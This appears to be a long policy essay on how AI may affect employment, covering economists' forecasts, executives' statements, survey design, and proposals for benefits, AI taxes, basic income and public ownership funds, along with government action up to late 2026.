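The second dispute also divides the excited camp. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has written that technology never destroys jobs, whereas Autor describes his hopes as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Tawil cites a study suggesting that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23% because they used the machines to make new products. This is encouraging, but a firm that automates can also grow by taking customers from its rivals.

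Different camps could also be right at different times. Tawil suggests that adoption might be slow at first, as the patient camp expects, until a research breakthrough removes the obstacles and one of the other two forecasts suddenly comes true.

### Why some economists became more worried

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that economists, who had often dismissed AI's threat to jobs, were starting to take it seriously, though most still saw little evidence of disruption in the job market. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, but thought it would (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026).

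Alex Imas was sceptical when ChatGPT came out, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. He changed his mind in late 2024, after OpenAI released a model that could reason through a question step by step. Molly Kinder changed her mind when AI agents arrived. She realised that Claude could do the basic research that she had done early in her career and now usually hired students and recent graduates to do.

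Both were responding to what AI could do rather than to employment figures, which had hardly changed. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, because job losses would lag behind the technology. But a research team does nearly all its work on computers, so its experience may not be a good guide to other workplaces. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told the newspaper that the discussion had focused too much on what the technology can do. Adoption can be slow, and many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them.

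Tyler Cowen, who still disagrees with the pessimists, told an audience in New York in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment," though he expects it to change most jobs. He thinks government, healthcare, universities and nonprofits, which make up 40% to 50% of the US economy, will be very slow to adjust (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth only from 2% to 2.5%.

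Cowen does expect some people to lose out, including lawyers, consultants and finance partners who spent decades earning elite credentials. He worries most about how people will cope with losing status. As in his 2013 reply to Yudkowsky about the Industrial Revolution, he is concerned about the transition rather than a permanent lack of work.

### The letter of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names its organisers as Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories two days later, including Cowen, Paul Krugman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

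The letter's signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They said such AI could displace jobs on a large scale and could also greatly raise living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study its economics and steer it towards complementing people.

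They didn't estimate how likely large-scale displacement was, how many jobs it might affect or whether displaced workers would find other work. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* points out that they didn't propose a specific policy either. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities.

This vagueness helps explain how people from all three of the Carnegie paper's camps could sign the letter. Cowen could sign and still believe that mass unemployment won't happen, because the letter treats displacement only as a possibility. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both prominent AI sceptics in the past, also signed. In a comment released with the letter, Acemoglu called for redirecting AI to benefit workers, as he had for years, so his signature doesn't show that he has abandoned his forecast of slow change.

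Bengio went a little further in a separate statement. He called it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies, and warned that letting market forces decide the outcome could leave most citizens behind, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

Brynjolfsson described the letter as a sign of "a notable change in the profession". He is not a neutral judge, because he helped to organise it and had expected large effects from AI for longer than most of his colleagues. Some signatories also have a direct stake in AI. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, according to Fortune (2026). Still, it would have been hard to get 16 Nobel laureates to sign such a statement a few years earlier, when the usual response to fears about automation was that past fears had been wrong.

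### What Amodei and Altman said

Amodei's best-known forecast, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%, comes from an interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The wording is the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei himself later wrote that AI could "displace" half of those jobs, which leaves open whether the workers would find new ones.

Some later accounts omit that the forecast was limited to entry-level jobs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs...*, refers to a claim that AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs. If a fifth of white-collar jobs were entry-level, the original forecast would mean that AI could eliminate a tenth of all white-collar jobs, rather than half.

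Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of American workers. Under the same assumption, eliminating half of the entry-level jobs in them would put roughly 6% of all workers out of a job. If none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. It would reach 20% only if AI also displaced many experienced or manual workers, or caused a wider slump.

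In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people with clear roles. Amodei argued that AI, by contrast, had improved within a few years, threatened junior workers in many fields at once and was quickly overcoming its weaknesses. He said he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

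He sounded more hopeful on 5 May at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal because they made coal cheaper to use.

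This protects jobs only if demand grows enough. Suppose 100 lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a month and AI takes over 90% of the work on each. The same lawyers could now draft 10,000. If demand only tripled, 30 lawyers would be enough. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei also said AI was moving faster than previous technologies and could cause "big disruption".

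Dario Amodei softened his forecast in May but did not withdraw it. In June he again warned that AI might cause significant, lasting job loss despite efforts to prevent it, and wrote that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (Business Today, 2026). A Bloomberg interviewer had also asked him, about a year after the original forecast, whether he stood by it. He replied that he was "still the same order of concern", according to Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions...*.

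On 26 May, Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects so far, because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. But he defended having raised the risk and said that "it still may" turn out to be real.

Altman's reversal was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* traces his views to 2014, when he warned of "a new idle class". In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. But by 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and in June 2025 he predicted that many jobs would disappear and that people would find new ones. In March 2026 he still worried that AI would upset the balance of power between labour and capital, and said he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it (Fortune, 2026).

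Other executives were never worried about mass unemployment. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has consistently predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and has criticised AI executives who warn otherwise.

### Commercial motives

Critics see commercial motives in both the warnings about job losses and the retreat from them. David Stout, who runs the AI company webAI, argued in *The billion-dollar justification* (February 2026) that AI giants need people to fear for their jobs. A product that could replace half of a company's junior staff is worth much more to investors than one that helps those staff write emails. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks such predictions are meant to be self-fulfilling, since employers who expect AI to be everywhere will hurry to buy it.

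AI companies can also profit from reassuring people about jobs. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, each at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion, and public opinion had turned against AI. In Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), the communications specialist Steve Dowling describes executives' statements about jobs as partly fundraising and partly ego. Noah Smith suggests that Altman may also want to discourage heavy regulation and present OpenAI as friendlier to workers than Anthropic.

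These motives are plausible, but they can explain almost anything an executive says. If a warning attracts investors and a reassurance calms voters, we can't infer much from either about what the speaker believes. Timing is a little more informative. Amodei repeated his warning in June, while his company was still reportedly preparing to sell shares, so a wish to calm the public before the sale doesn't explain his statements well. Altman's admission came at a convenient moment for OpenAI, but it also matched the employment data.

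Neither man's opinion is strong evidence about the labour market. They know more than outsiders about what the next models can do, but they have no comparable advantage in predicting how many contracts people will want once contracts are cheap.

### Surveys and how questions change the answers

Surveys include people who don't write essays or give interviews, but small differences in wording can change the answers by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, found an example of this in late 2023, when it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

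More recent surveys have again asked different questions. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Platformer reports that in June the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | When machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
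| AI researchers, 2023 | When machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI experts, 2026 | When AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |
| 16 economists, 2026 | Whether AI will raise or lower the number of jobs | 8 no net change, 5 losses, 3 growth |

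The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured a surgeon or a chief executive when asked about "every occupation" and something smaller when asked about "every task". The dates also change between surveys. In the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, they were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do, so neither date is a forecast of unemployment.

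The condition "if it does so this century" makes the 2026 dates look earlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching the milestone this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of reaching it by 2050. The forecaster would answer "2050" but believe AI has only a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The milestone also leaves out physical work, which the AI Impacts questions included.

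Answers depended even more on the assumed pace of AI progress in a survey of economists that the New York Times described in April 2026. Asked about the next five and 25 years, most expected slightly faster growth and no great departure from historical patterns. When they considered rapid progress in AI, which they thought unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. AI industry insiders gave fairly similar answers, according to the Oman Observer. An accurate news report on the survey could therefore emphasize either little change or millions of lost jobs, depending on which scenario it cited.

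"No net change", the most common answer among the Wall Street Journal's 16 economists, is also compatible with a lot of harm. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs and created 10 million others, the net change would be zero, but many of the people who lost their jobs might not get the new ones.

The word "could" is also imprecise, because someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance can both say that it could happen. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, September 2026) covered the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues that Anthropic had published. A loss of about that size occurs only in the most extreme scenario, and none of the scenarios has a probability attached. Carlini's forecast is easier to check, because it has a probability, a threshold and a deadline. However, unemployment just over its 10% threshold would be closer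 to a severe recession than to the Great Depression.

No survey appears to have put comparable questions to alignment researchers. A useful one would ask how likely they think unemployment is to exceed a stated rate by a stated date. It would ask separately how much of their field's effort the problem deserves, because a researcher could put the chance of mass unemployment at 50% and still think the field should spend no effort on it.

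## What governments could do and what researchers expect of them

Some workers who lose their jobs to AI may need support for only a few months while they look for an equally good job. Others may never earn a living wage again, even if they retrain or search for years. Governments would need different measures for each problem, and people who disagree about policy often disagree about which problem AI will cause.

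### Help for workers between jobs

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for up to 26 weeks in most US states. Kinder points out that it doesn't cover everyone. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise when unemployment did, and that researchers attribute this partly to differences between state rules.

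More generous benefits would give people longer to find a good job. But in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan and the law student Akhil Rajan argue that many jobs will still need people, and that generous benefits force employers to offer higher wages to fill them. Someone who receives $600 a week in benefits gains only $100 by taking a job that pays $700. Employers who can't afford to pay more will create fewer jobs.

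Retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. Kinder says it was among the worst-performing labour market policies when American factories were closing. She compares it to musical chairs, with fewer well-paid office jobs left in each round. She accepts that displaced professionals might do better than factory workers did, because they already have degrees and AI could shorten the training, but she remains sceptical.

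Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, are also sceptical of most retraining. (Dean Ball is a former White House adviser on AI.) They see more promise in state and local programmes run with employers who need the skills immediately. RAISE US plans to test such programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It has more than $500 million to spend, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). At $10,000 a person, $500 million would retrain 50,000 people. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, cognitive employment falls by about 20 million jobs, and the same sum would provide $25 per lost job.

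Tawil recommends that governments also design and pilot wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Suppose an accountant who earned $80,000 takes a job that pays $50,000. Insurance that covered half the gap would add $15,000 a year, usually for a year or two. Because workers receive the payments only once they have a new job, wage insurance encourages them to go back to work quickly. The economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that a small US scheme for older workers displaced by foreign trade got them back to work sooner. But wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job, and if wages fell permanently, the payments would end while workers were still earning less.

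### What a basic income would cost

A basic income would support people even if wages never recovered. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost:

270 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.24 trillion a year

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would use 62% of its revenue. It already spent about $1.8 trillion more than it collected. Cutting other benefits would save some money, but the average retired worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security and would be worse off with $1,000 instead. A person who lived alone and had no other income would also still be below the official poverty line of about $16,000 a year.

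Mass unemployment would also shrink the revenue available to pay for it:

| Federal revenue, 2025 fiscal year | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $2.66 trillion | Mostly wages |
| Payroll taxes | $1.75 trillion | Wages |
| Corporate income tax | $0.45 trillion | Profits |
| Tariffs and everything else | $0.38 trillion | Imports, fuel, estates and others |

If 70% of individual income tax comes from wages, taxes on wages raise about $3.6 trillion, or more than two-thirds of federal revenue. A 30% fall in total wages would reduce revenue by about $1.1 trillion if average tax rates stayed the same.

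Higher profits would make up for some of the lost tax revenue, but probably not all. An unmarried worker paid $80,000 brings in about $21,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share. If the employer replaces this worker with AI that costs $20,000 a year, it saves about $66,000 and pays 21% of that, or about $14,000, in corporate tax. The AI company and its shareholders may pay some tax too. But if competition forces the employer to pass on the savings in lower prices, the extra profit and the tax on it disappear.

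Rapid growth would make a basic income much more affordable. The $3.24 trillion is about a tenth of what the US economy produces in a year, and it would be a twentieth if AI doubled output. A government that could tax the new income would then have little trouble paying. Paying would be harder if many people lost their jobs before output had grown much.

Kinder thinks universal payments would fail during this period, which she calls the "messy middle." If the payment is small, a consultant who used to earn six figures will still be furious. If it is large enough to replace that income, she asks, why would anyone clean hospital floors or care for elderly people? The government also couldn't afford the larger payment, because giving every adult $120,000 a year would cost about $32 trillion, roughly the entire annual output of the United States.

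She concludes that governments should target help at displaced workers, but admits that this is hard to do well. The Rajans ask how officials would tell someone displaced by technology from someone who lost their job because business was bad or they were incompetent. They expect governments to avoid the question by making unemployment benefits more generous for everyone, as a first step towards a basic income. Leicht and Ball doubt that voters want a basic income. They say decades of polls show that Americans would rather work for their living.

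### Taxing AI or owning part of it

A tax on AI could pay for these measures, but its effects would depend on what the government taxed. A token tax would apply to tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill for use. Leicht and Ball object that the heaviest users of AI aren't necessarily the firms that replace the most people. For example, an old accounting firm might spend $10,000 on AI for each of its 100 accountants, or $1 million in all. A new competitor might employ five accountants, automate most of the work and spend $500,000. A 10% token tax would cost the old firm $100,000 and the new one only $50,000.

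Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead tax each automated task, which targets displacement more directly. But tax officials would have to work out which tasks a firm had automated, and a firm that had used AI from the start would have no record of people doing them.

Leicht and Ball prefer to raise the corporate income tax and make it more uniform, because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to AI developers, chip makers or the firms that use AI. This tax couldn't fund a basic income soon, because it would have to raise about seven times as much as it does now, which would require a rate of about 150% at today's profits. In a reply to *Betting on Humans* (2026), Zvi objects that corporate taxes do a lot of economic damage and that a consumption tax would be more efficient. Leicht and Ball rejected consumption taxes because people would see them on every bill, whereas voters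 want to know that those who profit from AI are paying their share.

Public ownership would give people a direct share of AI profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a fund in June 2026. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* sets the tax at 50% of their equity. The fund would pay dividends to the public and support education, health care and housing. It is modeled on Alaska's $89 billion oil fund, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justifies the tax by calling AI "a public resource" whose value comes from books, songs, computer code and other work by generations of people.

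At current valuations, the dividend would be small. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, each reportedly worth $1 trillion in May, would make a $1 trillion fund. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get about $150 a year. Paying each adult $1,000 a month at the same rate would require an $81 trillion fund. Adding other AI companies would still leave the fund far short of that.

A fund would grow if AI companies came to earn much of the national income, which is when people would need it most. Leicht and Ball consider it a bad bet because the profits might go elsewhere. If AI became a cheap commodity, for example, the companies that made it might earn very little while the firms that used it profited. A fund could reduce this risk by owning a wide range of assets. These could include data centres, since the owners of compute receive most of the gains in Restrepo's model.

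### Keeping people in demand

Other proposals aim to keep people in paid work. The mildest is to stop taxing human labour more heavily than AI. If a worker earns $80,000 and AI could do the same job for $83,000, the employer's share of payroll tax, about $6,100, makes the AI cheaper. Leicht and Ball want to move some of this tax onto investment in AI, without raising more money overall. Zvi agrees, but expects most jobs to disappear anyway if AI becomes much better than people. If AI could do the same $80,000 job for $5,000, a tax change of a few thousand dollars would still leave the worker far more expensive.

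Leicht and Ball's boldest proposal is a temporary subsidy for junior jobs. They worry that firms will stop hiring beginners before anyone learns how beginners could be useful alongside AI, and that a generation will lose the start of its career in the meantime. In their simplest version, an employer could deduct 50% of a new worker's wage from its taxable profits in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on for five years. The scheme would end after perhaps a decade.

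Since employers can already deduct wages as a business cost, this would presumably be an additional deduction. For a worker paid $60,000, it would be worth $6,300 in the first year (21% of $30,000) and $18,900 over five years. That might persuade a firm already close to hiring someone, but not one that could do the work with AI for a few thousand dollars. A tax credit for half the wage would be worth $30,000 in the first year and would cost the government far more. Either version would also pay employers for people they would have hired anyway. Zvi adds that firms might dismiss older workers to make room for subsidised ones.

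Sanders and OpenAI have suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. If the same amount of work remained, employers would need more people to do it. But an hour of work would cost 25% more (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25), which would give employers another reason to use AI unless workers produced 25% more per hour.

Governments could also ban automation in some jobs or require a review before layoffs. These measures would keep labour scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation prevents wages from collapsing, but the loss of output eventually becomes enormous. Leicht and Ball oppose such measures, citing research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, who found that strict job protection in Europe discourages innovation and new firms. When it is expensive to dismiss people, a company takes a bigger risk by opening a new division that might fail. This is a good argument against protection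 if AI will create plenty of new work for people, but it is weaker if AI can soon do the new work too, because a flexible economy would then create fewer human jobs.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or own. Suppose a US bank pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, then replaces it with AI from a California company for $2 million a year. The Philippines loses $10 million a year in export income, along with the taxes on the call centre workers' wages. The bank's savings and the AI company's profits are in the United States, and only the US government can easily tax them.

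If a bank in Manila replaced its staff with AI, the Philippines could tax the bank's profits or the AI it bought. A tax on AI use is therefore more practical than public ownership for a country that imports AI. But it can't replace the income lost when foreign customers no longer need the country's workers.

Richer countries could share their gains, but most give well under 1% of national income in foreign aid. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes that middle-sized countries jointly build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. Leicht mainly worries that countries without advanced AI would have little leverage over those that have it. A joint project might also earn some profit, though customers might still prefer American or Chinese models, and few poor countries could afford to join.

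AI could also help these countries by giving people cheap medical advice, lessons and software. A country may therefore gain overall even if some of its call centre workers lose their jobs, but its government would still have to find the money to support them.

### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments have mostly collected data and paid for training. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Labor Department to study how AI affects workers. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* is supposed to combine public and private data on jobs, skills and AI use. Its 41 founding partners include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, whose usage data researchers have relied on heavily. In April 2026 an official told FedScoop (2026) that the department hoped to unveil the hub in "the coming months", and in July the department still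 described it in the future tense.

The department has also encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published guidance on teaching people to use AI. The guidance sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026).

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills in Congress on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, most of them about data or training. One, from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, would require public companies, some private companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on jobs lost to AI. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and the bill would rely on companies' own reports.

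Later bills went much further:

| Sponsor and date | What the bill would do | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, June 2026 | Create a public fund that pays dividends | AI companies, through a one-time tax of half their shares |
| Greg Casar, August 2026 | Pay for new jobs in housing, infrastructure and care | AI developers and sellers, through a tax on AI use |
| Mark Kelly, September 2026 | Fund training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net | The AI industry |
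| Ron Wyden, October 2026 | Extend unemployment benefits and support people while they retrain | Data centre operators, through a separate bill |

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes Casar's bill as a response to possible mass unemployment. The jobs it funds would have to offer at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. This approach gives people work as well as income, but it depends on finding useful jobs that AI and robots can't do.

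Wyden's bill is the most detailed plan for temporary displacement. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, and people who lost their jobs to technology could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A new allowance would cover gig workers and others who don't qualify for ordinary benefits. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate, and Mollenkamp thinks Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

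Sanders's office had already published the most alarming official estimate. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, says AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including 89% of fast food and counter jobs, 64% of accounting jobs and 47% of truck driving jobs. The staff got these figures by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform.

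That makes the estimate very weak evidence. It relies on a language model's guess about which tasks machines could do, which doesn't establish what employers will do, and the total leaves out any new jobs. The staff acknowledge ChatGPT's limitations and call the result "one potential future", but the headline number has spread more widely than the caveat. The report also recommends a tax on robots, worker seats on company boards, a ban on share buybacks and better pensions. Several of these would help people with jobs but do little for those who can't find one.

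Some states are acting on their own. New York's legislature passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, and in August 2026 the bill's supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Other governments have also taken modest steps. In January 2026 the UK government announced a unit to study AI and the future of work, and promised AI training for 10 million workers by 2030. The EU's AI Act classifies many systems that screen job applicants or manage workers as high-risk, but doesn't stop employers from replacing people with AI. An EU fund helps pay for retraining after large layoffs, including those caused by automation.

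China is promoting AI while making some dismissals harder. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for rapid adoption across the economy. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company had acted unlawfully in dismissing a worker because AI had taken over the job. Rulings like this protect existing employees, but companies can still stop hiring.

### Whether governments would act in time

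One hopeful view is that governments will act once the harm is obvious. The best evidence comes from the pandemic, which showed that the US government can pay most people quickly when it wants to. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package within weeks of the first lockdowns, before most of the job losses had appeared in official figures. The package sent cheques to most adults and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

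However, the three rounds of pandemic cheques cost about $800 billion in total, a quarter of what a basic income of $1,000 a month would cost each year. Politicians also expected the emergency to end, and nobody had to prove why a restaurant had closed. If AI displaced workers over several years, people could argue throughout about whether AI was responsible.

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall predicts that if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, the backlash will be strong enough that politicians feel forced to act. Some estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. A two-point shift in the vote would have changed the winner of the 2024 presidential election.

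Hall calls his threshold arbitrary and admits he is speculating. The voting estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose and the economy did badly, whereas he imagines unemployment rising during a boom. Voters might be angrier if they saw others getting rich. They also respond to what happens to people like them, so a parent with a secure job might vote differently because their daughter can't find her first job.

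In May 2026, Hall argued that the backlash had not begun. AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, and no bill in Congress or the state legislatures combined populist measures with a plan for dealing with mass job losses. But a month later Sanders published his plan to take half of AI companies' shares, and Casar proposed his tax in August, while unemployment was still low. Politicians have started making radical proposals earlier than Hall expected, but his prediction about a wider backlash is still untested.

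Many researchers fear that help would arrive late and do little good, as it did when Chinese imports eliminated around two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Much of the damage was not visible in national figures. By Kinder's count, the country lost about 8 million manufacturing jobs to trade and automation over three decades and gained more than five times as many jobs elsewhere. But many factory workers never found comparable work, and their towns suffered for years.

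Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government's programme for workers displaced by trade, reached few of them. The economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the affected areas received far more money through disability, retirement and medical benefits. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022. Hall notes that Anthropic has proposed an "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme modelled on it, which would need to work much better than the original.

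This is the strongest precedent for the next few years, because AI would probably also hurt particular groups while the economy as a whole kept growing. Kinder expects a much faster response this time, though, because displaced professionals would live near the people who write the laws, vote at high rates and know how to organise. She is less confident that the response would be generous. Congress recently cut Medicaid and food assistance, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has put tens of millions of dollars into fighting a proposed tax on billionaires in California.

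### Whether governments would want to help

Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, describing an "intelligence curse" in which governments would lose their reason to help people whose work they no longer needed. The evidence from oil states is indirect, and it applies to a much later stage, when AI has replaced most workers and perhaps soldiers and officials too. In 2026, American politicians still need votes, and several are competing to offer workers more help.

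The Rajans expect governments to turn against AI companies if a few companies come to dominate the market. They think AI owners shouldn't assume that society will defend enormous profits from products that cause widespread job losses. A government could regulate AI prices or refuse to protect companies whose models competitors copy. The companies would lobby hard against this, but the Rajans think political pressure would stay strong if enough people were suffering. They also warn that new rules could set off a financial crisis, because AI companies have borrowed heavily and might be unable to repay their debts if the rules cut their profits.

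They think AI companies will more likely compete and keep prices low. Firms that used AI could then cut their prices and expand, creating jobs elsewhere, though many white-collar workers could still lose theirs. Governments would have fewer unusually large profits to tax, but people's savings would buy more because prices would be lower.

Other researchers worry that governments would overreact. Hall expects demands for bans on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to veto automation, and taxes far heavier than anything AI companies have proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published plans for public wealth funds and new taxes, but Hall doubts the public would accept a deal written by the companies responsible for the disruption. He points out that the New Deal came after strikes and pressure from radical movements, not from an offer by the rich.

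Some evidence supports this worry, such as the European research on job protection, but little so far comes from AI itself. Whether a ban would be an overreaction also depends on what else AI might do. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of growth would regret a long delay, while a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone might welcome one, even if voters demanded it only to save their jobs.

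Hall suggests preparing laws that take effect only if measured harm reaches a set level, so that Congress doesn't act on a false alarm or have to improvise in a panic. For example, AI companies could commit to sharing their profits if unemployment passed a set level. Wyden's extension of benefits works in a similar way, but the full 52 weeks would start only at 8.5% unemployment. If unemployment started at 4%, the backlash Hall describes could begin at 6%, well before the full extension took effect.

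The unemployment rate might never reach the trigger if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs or took badly paid ones, so a law could also use average pay and the share of prime-working-age people with a job.
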